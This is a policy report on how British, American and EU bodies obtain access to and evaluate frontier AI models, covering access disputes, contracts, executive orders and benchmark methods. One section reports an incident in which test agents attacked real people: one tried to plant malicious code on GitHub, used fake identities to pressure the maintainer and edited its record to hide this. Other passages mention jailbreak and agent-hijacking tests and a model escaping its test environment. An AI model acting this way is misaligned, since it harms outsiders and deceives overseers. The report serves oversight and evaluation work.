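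Black-box access was enough to show that Mythos Preview could take over a weak network, because the model did it. A claim that it could not do something worse would need the further access, especially if a developer or a minister intends to rely on that claim. Assessors can already inspect open-weight models in this way without the developer's permission. For closed models, Casper and colleagues' easiest recommendation to follow is that assessors state what access they had. The institute could have done this in April without revealing any secrets about the model.

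### What officials did with the result

Anthropic made the most important decision about Mythos Preview, which was not to release it to the public. In the model's system card, the company attributes the restricted release to its own findings and says its safety policy did not require the restriction. Anthropic also says it considered the external results in its overall risk assessment, so UK AISI may have had some influence, but nothing published shows that the decision would have been different without UK AISI's test.

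UK AISI used the result to advise organisations to install security updates, control who can use their systems and keep good logs. It directed them to Cyber Essentials, an existing scheme run by the National Cyber Security Centre. The centre published advice on using AI models to find security flaws, and had written a joint post with the institute about AI in cyber defence. The institute says it tracks progress to inform how governments prepare, then works with bodies such as the centre, which advise businesses. Using an existing scheme and the people who already run it is probably the easiest way for a new finding to have an effect, as the American cities' experience with letters suggests. The advice would have been sensible before the test, but the result gave organisations a reason to follow it sooner. There is no public count of how many did.

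The finding is harder to connect with any change in the law. In his July evidence, Narayan said that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, but by late August it had not announced mandatory testing before release. eWeek points out that such a law would have to specify whether it covered only the model or also an agent with tools, passwords and network access. RUSI's *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes between a model and the systems companies build with it, which can carry very different risks. In the April test, UK AISI gave Mythos Preview network access and told it to attack, so a law that covered only the model without its tools could have missed the ability the institute found.

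## Two interruptions to British testing in 2026

UK AISI needed a safe place to run a cyber attack and a developer willing to share the model when it tested Mythos Preview in April. In July the institute found that its test environment was not safe enough and stopped its riskiest cyber tests for about two months. In September, before those tests had resumed, the White House reportedly asked American developers to withhold new models from the institute.

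### Nineteen actions on the live internet

In late July, UK AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. It ran seven models on the two ranges, for 122 runs in all, with the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. The agents had internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. On the morning of 28 July, security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Within an hour they had stopped every run and isolated the machines, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

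Staff reviewed the records and found that since 25 July agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The institute found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

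The institute had given the agents the internet access they used, so they had not broken out of their test environment. The institute had accepted the risk of giving weaker models this access and did not reconsider it soon enough. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive outsiders. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to conclude it could not solve the task within the rules. But some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation.

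Unsanctioned actions occurred in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the 44 with the other five models. These rates are a poor guide to how the models would behave elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used. The institute also could not tell how far the agents believed they were in a fictional scenario. Even so, a test of capability accidentally produced unusually clear evidence of behaviour. Seven months earlier, the institute had reported that no model had shown harmful behaviour spontaneously.

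### The pause and what it cost

UK AISI disclosed the incident in a post that Cyber Daily dates to 4 August. By then it had told GitHub and contacted others who were affected. It promised tighter controls on internet access, monitoring that could block actions during a test, and tests designed on the assumption that a capable model might exceed its instructions. The institute also planned an independent review by METR, and in October it published its own analysis of why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* quotes Anthropic thanking the institute for its leadership and OpenAI saying that developers and outside evaluators needed to improve test environments together.

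On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made the three changes, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, and could now resume "most" of its evaluation work.

The pause had applied only to the highest-risk cyber tests, and AISI still tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September. Later that month, AISI reported that, in simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that the victim relies on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. The simulations apparently let AISI study the behaviour seen in July without putting outsiders at risk.

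Anthropic had also stopped some testing. At the end of July it disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet and other companies' systems during tests in a badly configured outside environment. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports that the company paused external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models for several weeks, which would have delayed even testers whose own laboratories were secure.

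Accidents like these make it harder to collect good statistics. Suppose that each run has a 3 per cent chance of an unsanctioned action, which is about the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the runs are independent. The chance of at least one such action is then about 26 per cent in 10 runs (1 − 0.97¹⁰) and about 95 per cent in 100 runs. Testers need about 100 failed attempts to rule out a success rate above 3 per cent. An institute that wants firm conclusions therefore can't rely on unsanctioned actions being rare and needs an environment that stops them.

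The controls can also distort the results. A criminal's agent would have full internet access, so testing an agent without that access may underestimate the danger. Anthropic has built a classifier that ends a task when a model aggressively probes its test environment. Testers want some probing in a hacking test, so a control like this could end a run that was about to succeed. UK AISI hopes finer controls will keep its tests realistic. For example, it could let agents download tools but not post messages.

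### A request from the White House

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September only for a group of American organisations. Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute did not have the model. He added that it still had early access to some of the world's most capable models, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad as soon as possible, according to enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek account of a Politico report.

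That report came out on 24 September, two days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked both companies not to give UK AISI new models until American agencies had reviewed them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* says that Politico had two unnamed sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. The official said that the White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model.

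A British official, also unnamed, confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose article Business Standard ran as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Bloomberg called the request a change of policy, which is hard to reconcile with the senior official's account. Both accounts could be partly right if American agencies had reviewed GPT-6 Astra quickly enough for UK AISI to test it before release. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, and Anthropic declined to comment to Politico. British officials played down the effect and said the two governments were working closely together. The evidence for the request is therefore fairly strong, but nobody at the White House or either company appears to have confirmed it under their own name.

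On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its position, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, by then AI minister, announced that the government had been working with Washington to "retain" the institute's access. In his speech he partly credited a recent summit with King Charles, where ministers and technology executives had talked. According to NDTV Profit, when asked whether the arrangement would last, he told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

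The 17 days that Cavanaugh and Camilleri count match the gap between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The real interruption may have been longer or shorter, since neither government has published the date of the request or of its withdrawal. For Mythos 5.1, the institute had been waiting almost six weeks when Narayan spoke. He named only one of the models it was now testing, Gemini 4 Argon, and its developer, Google, was not among the companies in Politico's report. According to a Reuters article in the Indian Express, ministers had never confirmed any wider loss of access.

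There is better evidence that access to OpenAI's models returned, or never fully stopped. On 1 December UK AISI published results from tests of GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra with their safeguards disabled. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) does not say whether the institute had GPT-6.2 Astra before release. The tests used Zero Energy, a simulated company network with much stronger defences than The Last Ones but no staff watching for intruders. Both models took control of the research systems in every completed run. A fault in the range's router made this easier than the institute intended, so checking that a test works as planned was still a problem four months after the July incident.

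The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the same range. If the institute had lost access after testing Sol, its latest evidence would have suggested that AI agents could not succeed on a network like this, and one new model would have made that conclusion wrong.

### A legal right of access

Only legislation could give UK AISI the power to make a developer share a model. Some British politicians have pressed Burnham for stricter regulation of American developers. With a legal right of access, the institute would depend less on the goodwill of the companies it assesses, so it would have less reason to soften unfavourable findings. Parliament could set a minimum number of days for testing and require developers to supply the version they plan to release. The same rules would apply to every developer, so a company that cooperated would not lose time to a rival that refused.

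The main worry is that compulsion would end informal cooperation. Parliament can require a company to hand over a model, but other help is hard to specify in a statute, such as Anthropic's explanations of how its safeguards work or an engineer mentioning that a test looks wrong. If a bad answer could lead to a fine, company lawyers would probably check every answer, and the institute might get only what the law listed.

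This is plausible, but the risk may be smaller than it sounds. Developers get free expert testing and some public credibility from the institute, and they would still want both under a law. Parliament could also keep the voluntary arrangements and use the legal power only for companies that refuse. The law would then have to define refusal, since a company can cooperate slowly or offer weaker access without ever saying no.

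The September dispute exposed a more serious difficulty. If the reports are right, the White House was the obstacle, and a British law would have required Anthropic to share a model that the US government wanted to keep in the United States. Earlier in 2026, according to Bloomberg, the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. A company under such an order would probably not break it to comply with British law. Britain's strongest sanction would probably be to block sales of the company's products in Britain, which would have little effect for a model like Mythos 5.1 that was not on sale there. Google DeepMind might be easier to compel because its headquarters are in London, but its owner is also American.

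A legal right would therefore help most when a developer is reluctant and its own government has no objection. It would not have shortened the pause after the July incident, when UK AISI had the models but could not safely run its riskiest tests. If the government forces a company to hand over a model, it also has to decide who pays for any damage the model does during a test, and the July incident makes that a practical question.

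### Other ways to keep the evidence coming

Britain could instead negotiate access with other governments, as it did in April 2024, when the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly and share access to them. They tested OpenAI's o1 together that year, and in July 2026 they jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model. But the agreement did not prevent the September request, which is the best argument against relying on another one. The country where the developers are based can suspend such an arrangement whenever its priorities change. Britain can make suspension less attractive by offering things the Americans would miss, such as its testing software, which evaluators in the United States already use. UK AISI's 2026 agreements with Germany and Australia can help it improve its methods, but neither country is home to a leading frontier developer.

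UK AISI can test open-weight models without negotiating for access, and no government can take them back once the institute has downloaded them. But they lag behind closed models. In 2026 the institute found that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had cyber abilities similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. This lag gives officials some time to prepare for abilities that anyone will soon be able to download, but only if someone has tested the closed model first. Without access to closed models, the institute would lose most of that warning.

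Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that UK AISI should also help build a British assurance industry of private companies that check AI systems for customers. The institute could help set the requirements for assessing AI in critical infrastructure, and Britain's national accreditation body could certify companies that meet them. Much of this work would not depend on early access to frontier models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that the work goes beyond the institute's remit as a security research body and could overstretch its technical staff. The institute could also end up setting the standards for its own suppliers. Certification would not solve the access problem, because a certified company would still need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

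## How the United States tests open-weight and unreleased models

Like its British counterpart, the US centre tests both open-weight models, which anyone can download, and unreleased ones, which it needs the developer's permission to test. It has published detailed results on Chinese open-weight models but much less about its tests of unreleased American ones.

### Testing DeepSeek without its help

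In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that quickly became popular outside China. A former State Department official writes in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that the centre tested R1 within a week, but that the results stayed in the Commerce Department for months while its leaders hesitated. In July, President Trump's AI Action Plan directed the taxpayer-funded centre to study Chinese frontier models and publish evaluations of them.

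The centre published that answer on 30 September. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the centre compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. Some benchmarks were public, and the centre had built others with universities and federal agencies. The best American model solved over 20 per cent more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Under a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. The centre also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions that divert an agent from its user's task. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than those built on the American models.

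The jailbreak and hijacking results matter to different people. A low jailbreak rate would not stop a determined criminal, who can download an open-weight model and train its safeguards away. The hijacking result matters to companies that use the model, because a hijacker controls only what the model reads and cannot retrain it.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that American AI dominates. South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) highlighted the word "adversary". Critics already doubted the centre's purpose. When Lutnick renamed it in June 2025, Oduro's *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (2025) pointed out that its new tasks included ensuring American dominance of international AI standards. A body with that task has a motive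 to choose comparisons that favour American models. For example, the centre's finding that DeepSeek's models cost more rested on a comparison with one American model, which performed about as well for 35 per cent less. Choosing a different model could have reversed the result.

### The centre's reply

The centre's later reports answer some of this criticism. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from December 2025, reports that the model, made by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on one mathematics test. The centre also found that the model agreed with about 26 per cent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese, but only 7 per cent when asked in English.

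NIST gave the fullest reply in May 2026, in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). This time the centre explained how it had chosen the American model for the cost comparison. It ruled out models that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 per cent lower than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41 per cent higher. The centre would probably not have published this result if it only wanted to promote American products.

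The centre also said that it had committed to its benchmarks in advance and had not picked them based on the results. That is the right safeguard, but outsiders cannot verify it, and the set had changed a good deal since December. Publishing the list before each evaluation would let anyone check.

Without DeepSeek's help, the centre had to make sure for itself that it was running V4 Pro properly. It used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's own score on a set of science questions. This makes a basic error unlikely, though it doesn't show that the centre's standard agent software suited V4 Pro on longer tasks. The centre also had no training records, so it could not look up whether the model had already seen the test questions. It had the weights and could have trained the model further to look for hidden abilities, but a tester with black-box access could have set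 all the tasks behind its published results.

### Two months behind, or eight

V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, according to DeepSeek's own figures, but about as capable as GPT-5, released eight months earlier, according to the centre's. The scores below, in per cent, show where the difference comes from.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
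|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| PortBench (software, held out) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, held out) | 79 | 63 | 46 |

V4 Pro did much worse on the two held-out tests, whose questions the tester keeps from developers, than on mathematics and science. DeepSeek may have trained the model on material resembling the public tests, or it may have reported the tests on which the model did best. The gap may also arise because the mathematics tests are now so easy that leading models get similar scores on them.

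To turn many scores into one, the centre borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A computer finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. The centre reports ability on a scale where an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, a 460-point gap that multiplies the odds by about 14. On a task that V4 Pro solves 20 per cent of the time (odds of 0.25), GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 78 per cent of the time.

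A single number can't show that a model is good at mathematics and mediocre at hacking. It also depends on how much each field counts. The centre weighted five fields equally but ran V4 Pro on only one test of abstract reasoning, so that test seems to have counted as much as the three mathematics tests combined. It was also one of the tests V4 Pro did badly on, so with other reasonable weights the gap might have been somewhat smaller than eight months.

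In July 2026, UK AISI estimated that leading open models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. This doesn't contradict the centre's estimate, because the centre compared Chinese models with American ones, and did so in five fields rather than one. The centre's estimate also covers only models that developers had released to the public. If American companies keep their strongest models back, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, Chinese models are further behind the best American ones than the centre estimated.

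UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, together in July. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week after the model's release and a few days before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting 41 tasks based on flaws in the Chrome browser, but it never gained full control of the target. The most capable models did so in 20 of the tasks on average.

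Kimi K3 took over The Last Ones, a simulated company network, in one of ten attempts. Its true success rate could be anywhere from 2 to 40 per cent, by Wilson's method. Mythos Preview had been the first model to take over the network, in April, so on full takeovers Kimi K3 trailed it by only about three months. On average, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6, which was five months older. Officials estimating how long defenders have before criminals can download such an ability should probably plan for three months rather than five, since an attacker needs to succeed only once.

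### Agreements with five developers

The centre gets far more help with American models. Under its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, it reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test models before release, according to CNA's *US AI Safety Institute director leaves role*. It added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, when NIST also announced that the centre had renegotiated the older ones to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. Specialists from other agencies can join the evaluations, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments.

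The centre can often test an American model before release and without its full safeguards, but the public learns little about the results. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the three new agreements in May, without explanation. Transformer adds that the developers' reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by the US centre. The centre may have found fewer, or it may have reported them privately.

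### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that moved the main decisions about unreleased models away from the centre. Section 3 of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave those decisions to the Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence. They had to consult the Commerce Department through NIST, but the order does not name the centre.

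Within 60 days, these agencies had to develop a classified benchmark for AI models' cyber capabilities. They also had to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework. A developer finishing a model that is very good at finding security flaws can ask the government whether the framework covers it. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the developer can help choose. These partners might include a bank or an electricity company that would use the model to find and repair its own weaknesses. The public could get the model later still. The order sets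 30 days as a maximum, so a developer could offer three. The framework covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous solely because of its knowledge of biology would not qualify.

Section 3 states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. The Congressional Research Service notes the weakness that a major developer can decline to take part.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to a letter from five Democratic senators published in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the last restrictions on 30 June. It had cited a security concern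 that it did not disclose, and the senators write that the concern was later described as a narrow jailbreak. Seeing that the government has other ways to control a release may make developers more reluctant to decline a voluntary review.

The centre seems to have tested one of these models only days before Anthropic took it offline, and its director was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. Transformer nevertheless describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle among presidential advisers and business leaders, in which the centre's work had little influence. If that account is right, the government had timely results from its own experts, but the people in charge decided mainly for other reasons.

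### An unpublished framework

A White House official said the agencies had finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. The White House presented it to companies on 4 August but has not published it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out that the order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. An official answered that the government doesn't have to publish something just because it is unclassified, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian account of Axios' reporting.

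What is known about the White House framework for testing AI models comes mostly from unnamed sources. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the framework would probably resemble the evaluations already under way. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists those three companies among the participants, along with Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. Nobody outside the process knows how the government chooses trusted partners or, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), whether they include foreign governments. Whether foreign governments are included became a pressing question in September,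 when the White House reportedly asked developers to withhold models from UK AISI. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still secret.

Keeping the threshold secret may be justified, because publishing it would tell a foreign government which abilities the NSA considers dangerous. The harm from publishing the confidentiality rules or the criteria for choosing partners is less clear. Keeping those secret mainly hurts smaller developers, who cannot tell what they would be agreeing to.

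In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agencies can catch a mistake. The Defense Department already pays for research centres with secure buildings and cleared staff, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Liu proposes that these centres act as outside assessors, with the agencies keeping the final decision and NIST publishing the criteria for trusted partners.

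These centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they take no money from developers, and they could see the classified tests. That makes them better placed than most private auditors, but they are less independent of the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so an assessor that found fault with the NSA's benchmark would be criticising part of its own sponsor. Outside assessment would also use up some of the 30 days.

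### The halt in publication

A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was restricting the centre. Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to the White House on 26 June about reports that the centre had been told to stop publishing its evaluations. He asked for the centre to resume publishing them as far as possible, partly because the centre's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid insecure models.

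The halt was partial, since the assessment of Kimi K3 appeared in July. Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained in August that the centre had stopped publishing results on censorship and propaganda, which the AI Action Plan had asked for. That change seems to predate the halt, because the V4 Pro report in May covered only capabilities and cost. On 8 November AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre had stopped publishing its safety research. The administration has not publicly explained why.

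The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Chris Fall replaced him and resigned in July. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has been running the centre as well, and it still had no permanent head in November.

Congress gives the centre $10 million a year, though Transformer puts this year's total at about $15 million, including part of a loan from a federal technology fund. A bill before the House would authorise $20 million and write the centre's role into law. A former official writing in Just Security thinks $60 million a year would pay for regular testing, including of Chinese models.

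### Guidance and benchmarks that still appeared

NIST continued to produce other work as the centre's evaluations stopped appearing. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that one of NIST's divisions launched a programme in July that lets researchers test models against data NIST does not release. NIST has also published guidance on monitoring AI systems after release. This work helps people run better tests, but it doesn't reveal what the centre found when it tested a particular model.

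DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that the American company Scale AI built with the centre, comes closer. Scale AI and the centre have worked together under a research agreement since February 2025. The government chose chemistry as the benchmark's subject. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, DualChem has 600 questions, such as how to synthesise a protein, whose answers could be used for good or bad purposes. Experts selected the questions, and evaluators with doctorates reviewed them.

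Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the questions. The models were right about half the time, and the best reached roughly 67 per cent. Scale's researchers expected models to refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, but found no such pattern. Even when a model identified a question as potentially dangerous, it usually answered.

Scale says the benchmark helps to measure uplift, but like the biology benchmarks, it can't show how much a novice gains. Scale also has a commercial interest, since it builds tests for companies and governments. It told FedScoop that it could produce more in any field the government cares about. The results are still useful to officials, but Scale published them, and they don't show what the centre concluded about any of the 30 models.

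### Closer to the White House

AP also reported in November that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two unnamed former government officials. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre.

Critics told AP that the centre might now alter or soften its findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought the arrangement could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. The events of June partly support this second view. People with influence over the president decided what happened to Anthropic's models, and the centre, several layers down in the Commerce Department, was not among them. Britain's experience also supports it. UK AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and Burnham moved the institute to the centre of government in July, yet it still publishes findings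 that embarrass developers and itself.

The American arrangement is riskier because it is informal. No public document sets out who may delay a report or change its wording, and the centre has no permanent director to object. If the centre published its results regularly, outsiders could at least notice when an expected report was missing.

### What secrecy protects

Some secrecy makes tests better, because developers can't train their models on questions they have never seen. V4 Pro's weak results on the held-out tests show why the centre wants held-out tests of its own. Publishing a good test of chemical or cyber weapons capabilities may also spread the knowledge that the test is meant to help contain.

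Testers can more easily keep their questions secret when a model is open-weight. The centre ran V4 Pro on computers under its own control, so DeepSeek never saw the questions. If a developer hosts an unreleased model on its own servers, it may be able to read every question the testers send, and those questions could end up in later training data. Testing in a classified environment should prevent this, which is a good reason for the agreements to allow it.

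Classified testing leaves fewer people able to find mistakes. For example, a classified benchmark might have 100 tasks and require a model to solve 80 to count as a covered frontier model. If faults in the test make 25 of the tasks impossible, no model can reach the threshold, and the NSA could take the low scores as reassurance. Such faults are common enough to worry about, as UK AISI found with the router in its Zero Energy range. Researchers who downloaded Kimi K3 could check the public claims about it. Khanna's letter cites one who reported in August that the model had escaped its test environment and reached the open internet. Nobody outside the government and the developer can check claims about an unreleased model in this way.

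The centre could reduce this drawback without revealing the questions it still uses. It could publish the number of tasks, the uncertainty in the scores and the share of tasks that human experts had solved, and release old questions once it had replaced them. It already did some of this for DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose developer had not agreed to be tested. The five American developers have agreed to testing, so they would have weak grounds to object to similar disclosures about their models once those are on sale.

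## How the European AI Office buys and compels evidence

The AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents about frontier models on the EU market, test those models and fine developers that refuse. The AI Office does this work for the Commission and has money for outside specialists. In the United States, developers can decline to have their models tested.

### Six contracts

In 2025 the AI Office invited bids for €9.08 million of technical help. The money came from the Digital Europe Programme, and bids were due on 25 August, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025). The Act's rules for general-purpose models had taken effect three weeks before that deadline, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year, which gave it time to build some tests first.

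The office divided the work into six lots, each a separate contract. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post by a procurement consultant, lists their planned values.

| Lot | Subject | Planned value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | €1.8 million |
| 2 | Cyber offence | €2 million |
| 3 | Loss of control, for example over a model that deceives people | €1.8 million |
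| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination | €1.2 million |
| 6 | Software and methods for testing AI agents | €1.08 million |

The fifth lot includes bias and threats to freedom of speech, which Kyle excluded from UK AISI's work. At least two of the contracts run for about three years. If all six do, the office will spend about €3 million a year on them, a small fraction of UK AISI's budget.

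### One lot from workshop to test

The research non-profit FAR.AI leads the group that won the first lot, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). Its partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on risk modelling. The subcontractors, GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp, provide further expertise.

The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, sets out the tasks. The group first holds workshops with AI Office staff to produce a risk model, a set of scenarios and thresholds. If one scenario were a biology graduate trying to grow a dangerous virus, participants would judge which steps a chatbot could make easier and decide what test result should worry the office. Setting that threshold in advance makes it harder for a developer to complain that officials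 changed it after seeing its score.

Next, the group assembles tests that match the scenarios. Some already exist, such as SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. SecureBio will also write new tests for scenarios that existing ones miss, and compare models' scores with those of human experts (SecureBio, 2026). The new tests will be private to the Commission, for the same reason that the US centre keeps some of its tests from developers.

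The group also writes a standard procedure and a reporting template, so that the office can assess models consistently, even a year apart. It briefs the office regularly on new models, incidents and elicitation techniques. On request, it can carry out more complex work, including red-teaming and uplift studies. But a single laboratory trial like Active Site's, which cost $1.9 million, would use up most of the lot's planned value, so the office will probably have to rely on written tests and red-teaming.

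### Suppliers with other clients

Several of these suppliers also work for other governments. SecureBio had already won a contract for similar evaluations from the US centre. SaferAI reviewed UK AISI's methods of assessing risk. FAR.AI works with UK AISI and with a consortium run by NIST. It also says in *From Discovery to Deployment* that it red-teamed OpenAI's GPT-5, though it is unclear whether OpenAI paid for that.

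Governments that share suppliers save money because no one has to write the same virology questions for each of them. But their agreement is less convincing. If the US, the UK and the EU all conclude that a model knows too little virology to be dangerous, their findings may look independent even though the same few people wrote all three tests.

The consultancy Technopolis Group won the fifth lot, with partners including the Dutch research organisation TNO and academics from Leiden and Oxford. Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* says the firm had earlier helped the office prepare the Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show they comply with the Act. The firm will now build risk models, tests and a compliance toolkit to help enforce the Act. Because it helped prepare the rules, Technopolis knows them well but is badly placed to notice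 any faults in them.

FAR.AI will do red-teaming for the manipulation lot as a subcontractor. It is less clear who leads that lot or who won the lots on cyber offence, loss of control and agents. Neither FAR.AI nor Technopolis gave the value of its contract when it announced its win.

FAR.AI's win shows that specialists could compete with the usual consultancies. The procurement consultant had worried that those consultancies would win all the lots because they knew the paperwork, even if they knew little about AI. The consultant also advised organisations with fewer than 15 staff to bid with a partner, which may help explain why so many suppliers share such small contracts.

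### The powers, article by article

The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, describes the main powers in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026).

| Article | What it allows |
|---|---|
| 89 | The AI Office monitors developers, and companies that build on a model can complain about its developer |
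| 90 | The scientific panel can alert the office to a risk |
| 91 | The Commission can demand documents and information |
| 92 | The Commission can evaluate a model and demand access to it |
| 93 | The Commission can require a developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| 101 | The Commission can fine a developer |

The scientific panel has 60 independent experts. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* names Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as the lead scientific adviser. The AI Office can evaluate a model when the developer's documents leave questions open or after the panel issues an alert, so an expert who finds something alarming in a published model has a formal way to start an investigation.

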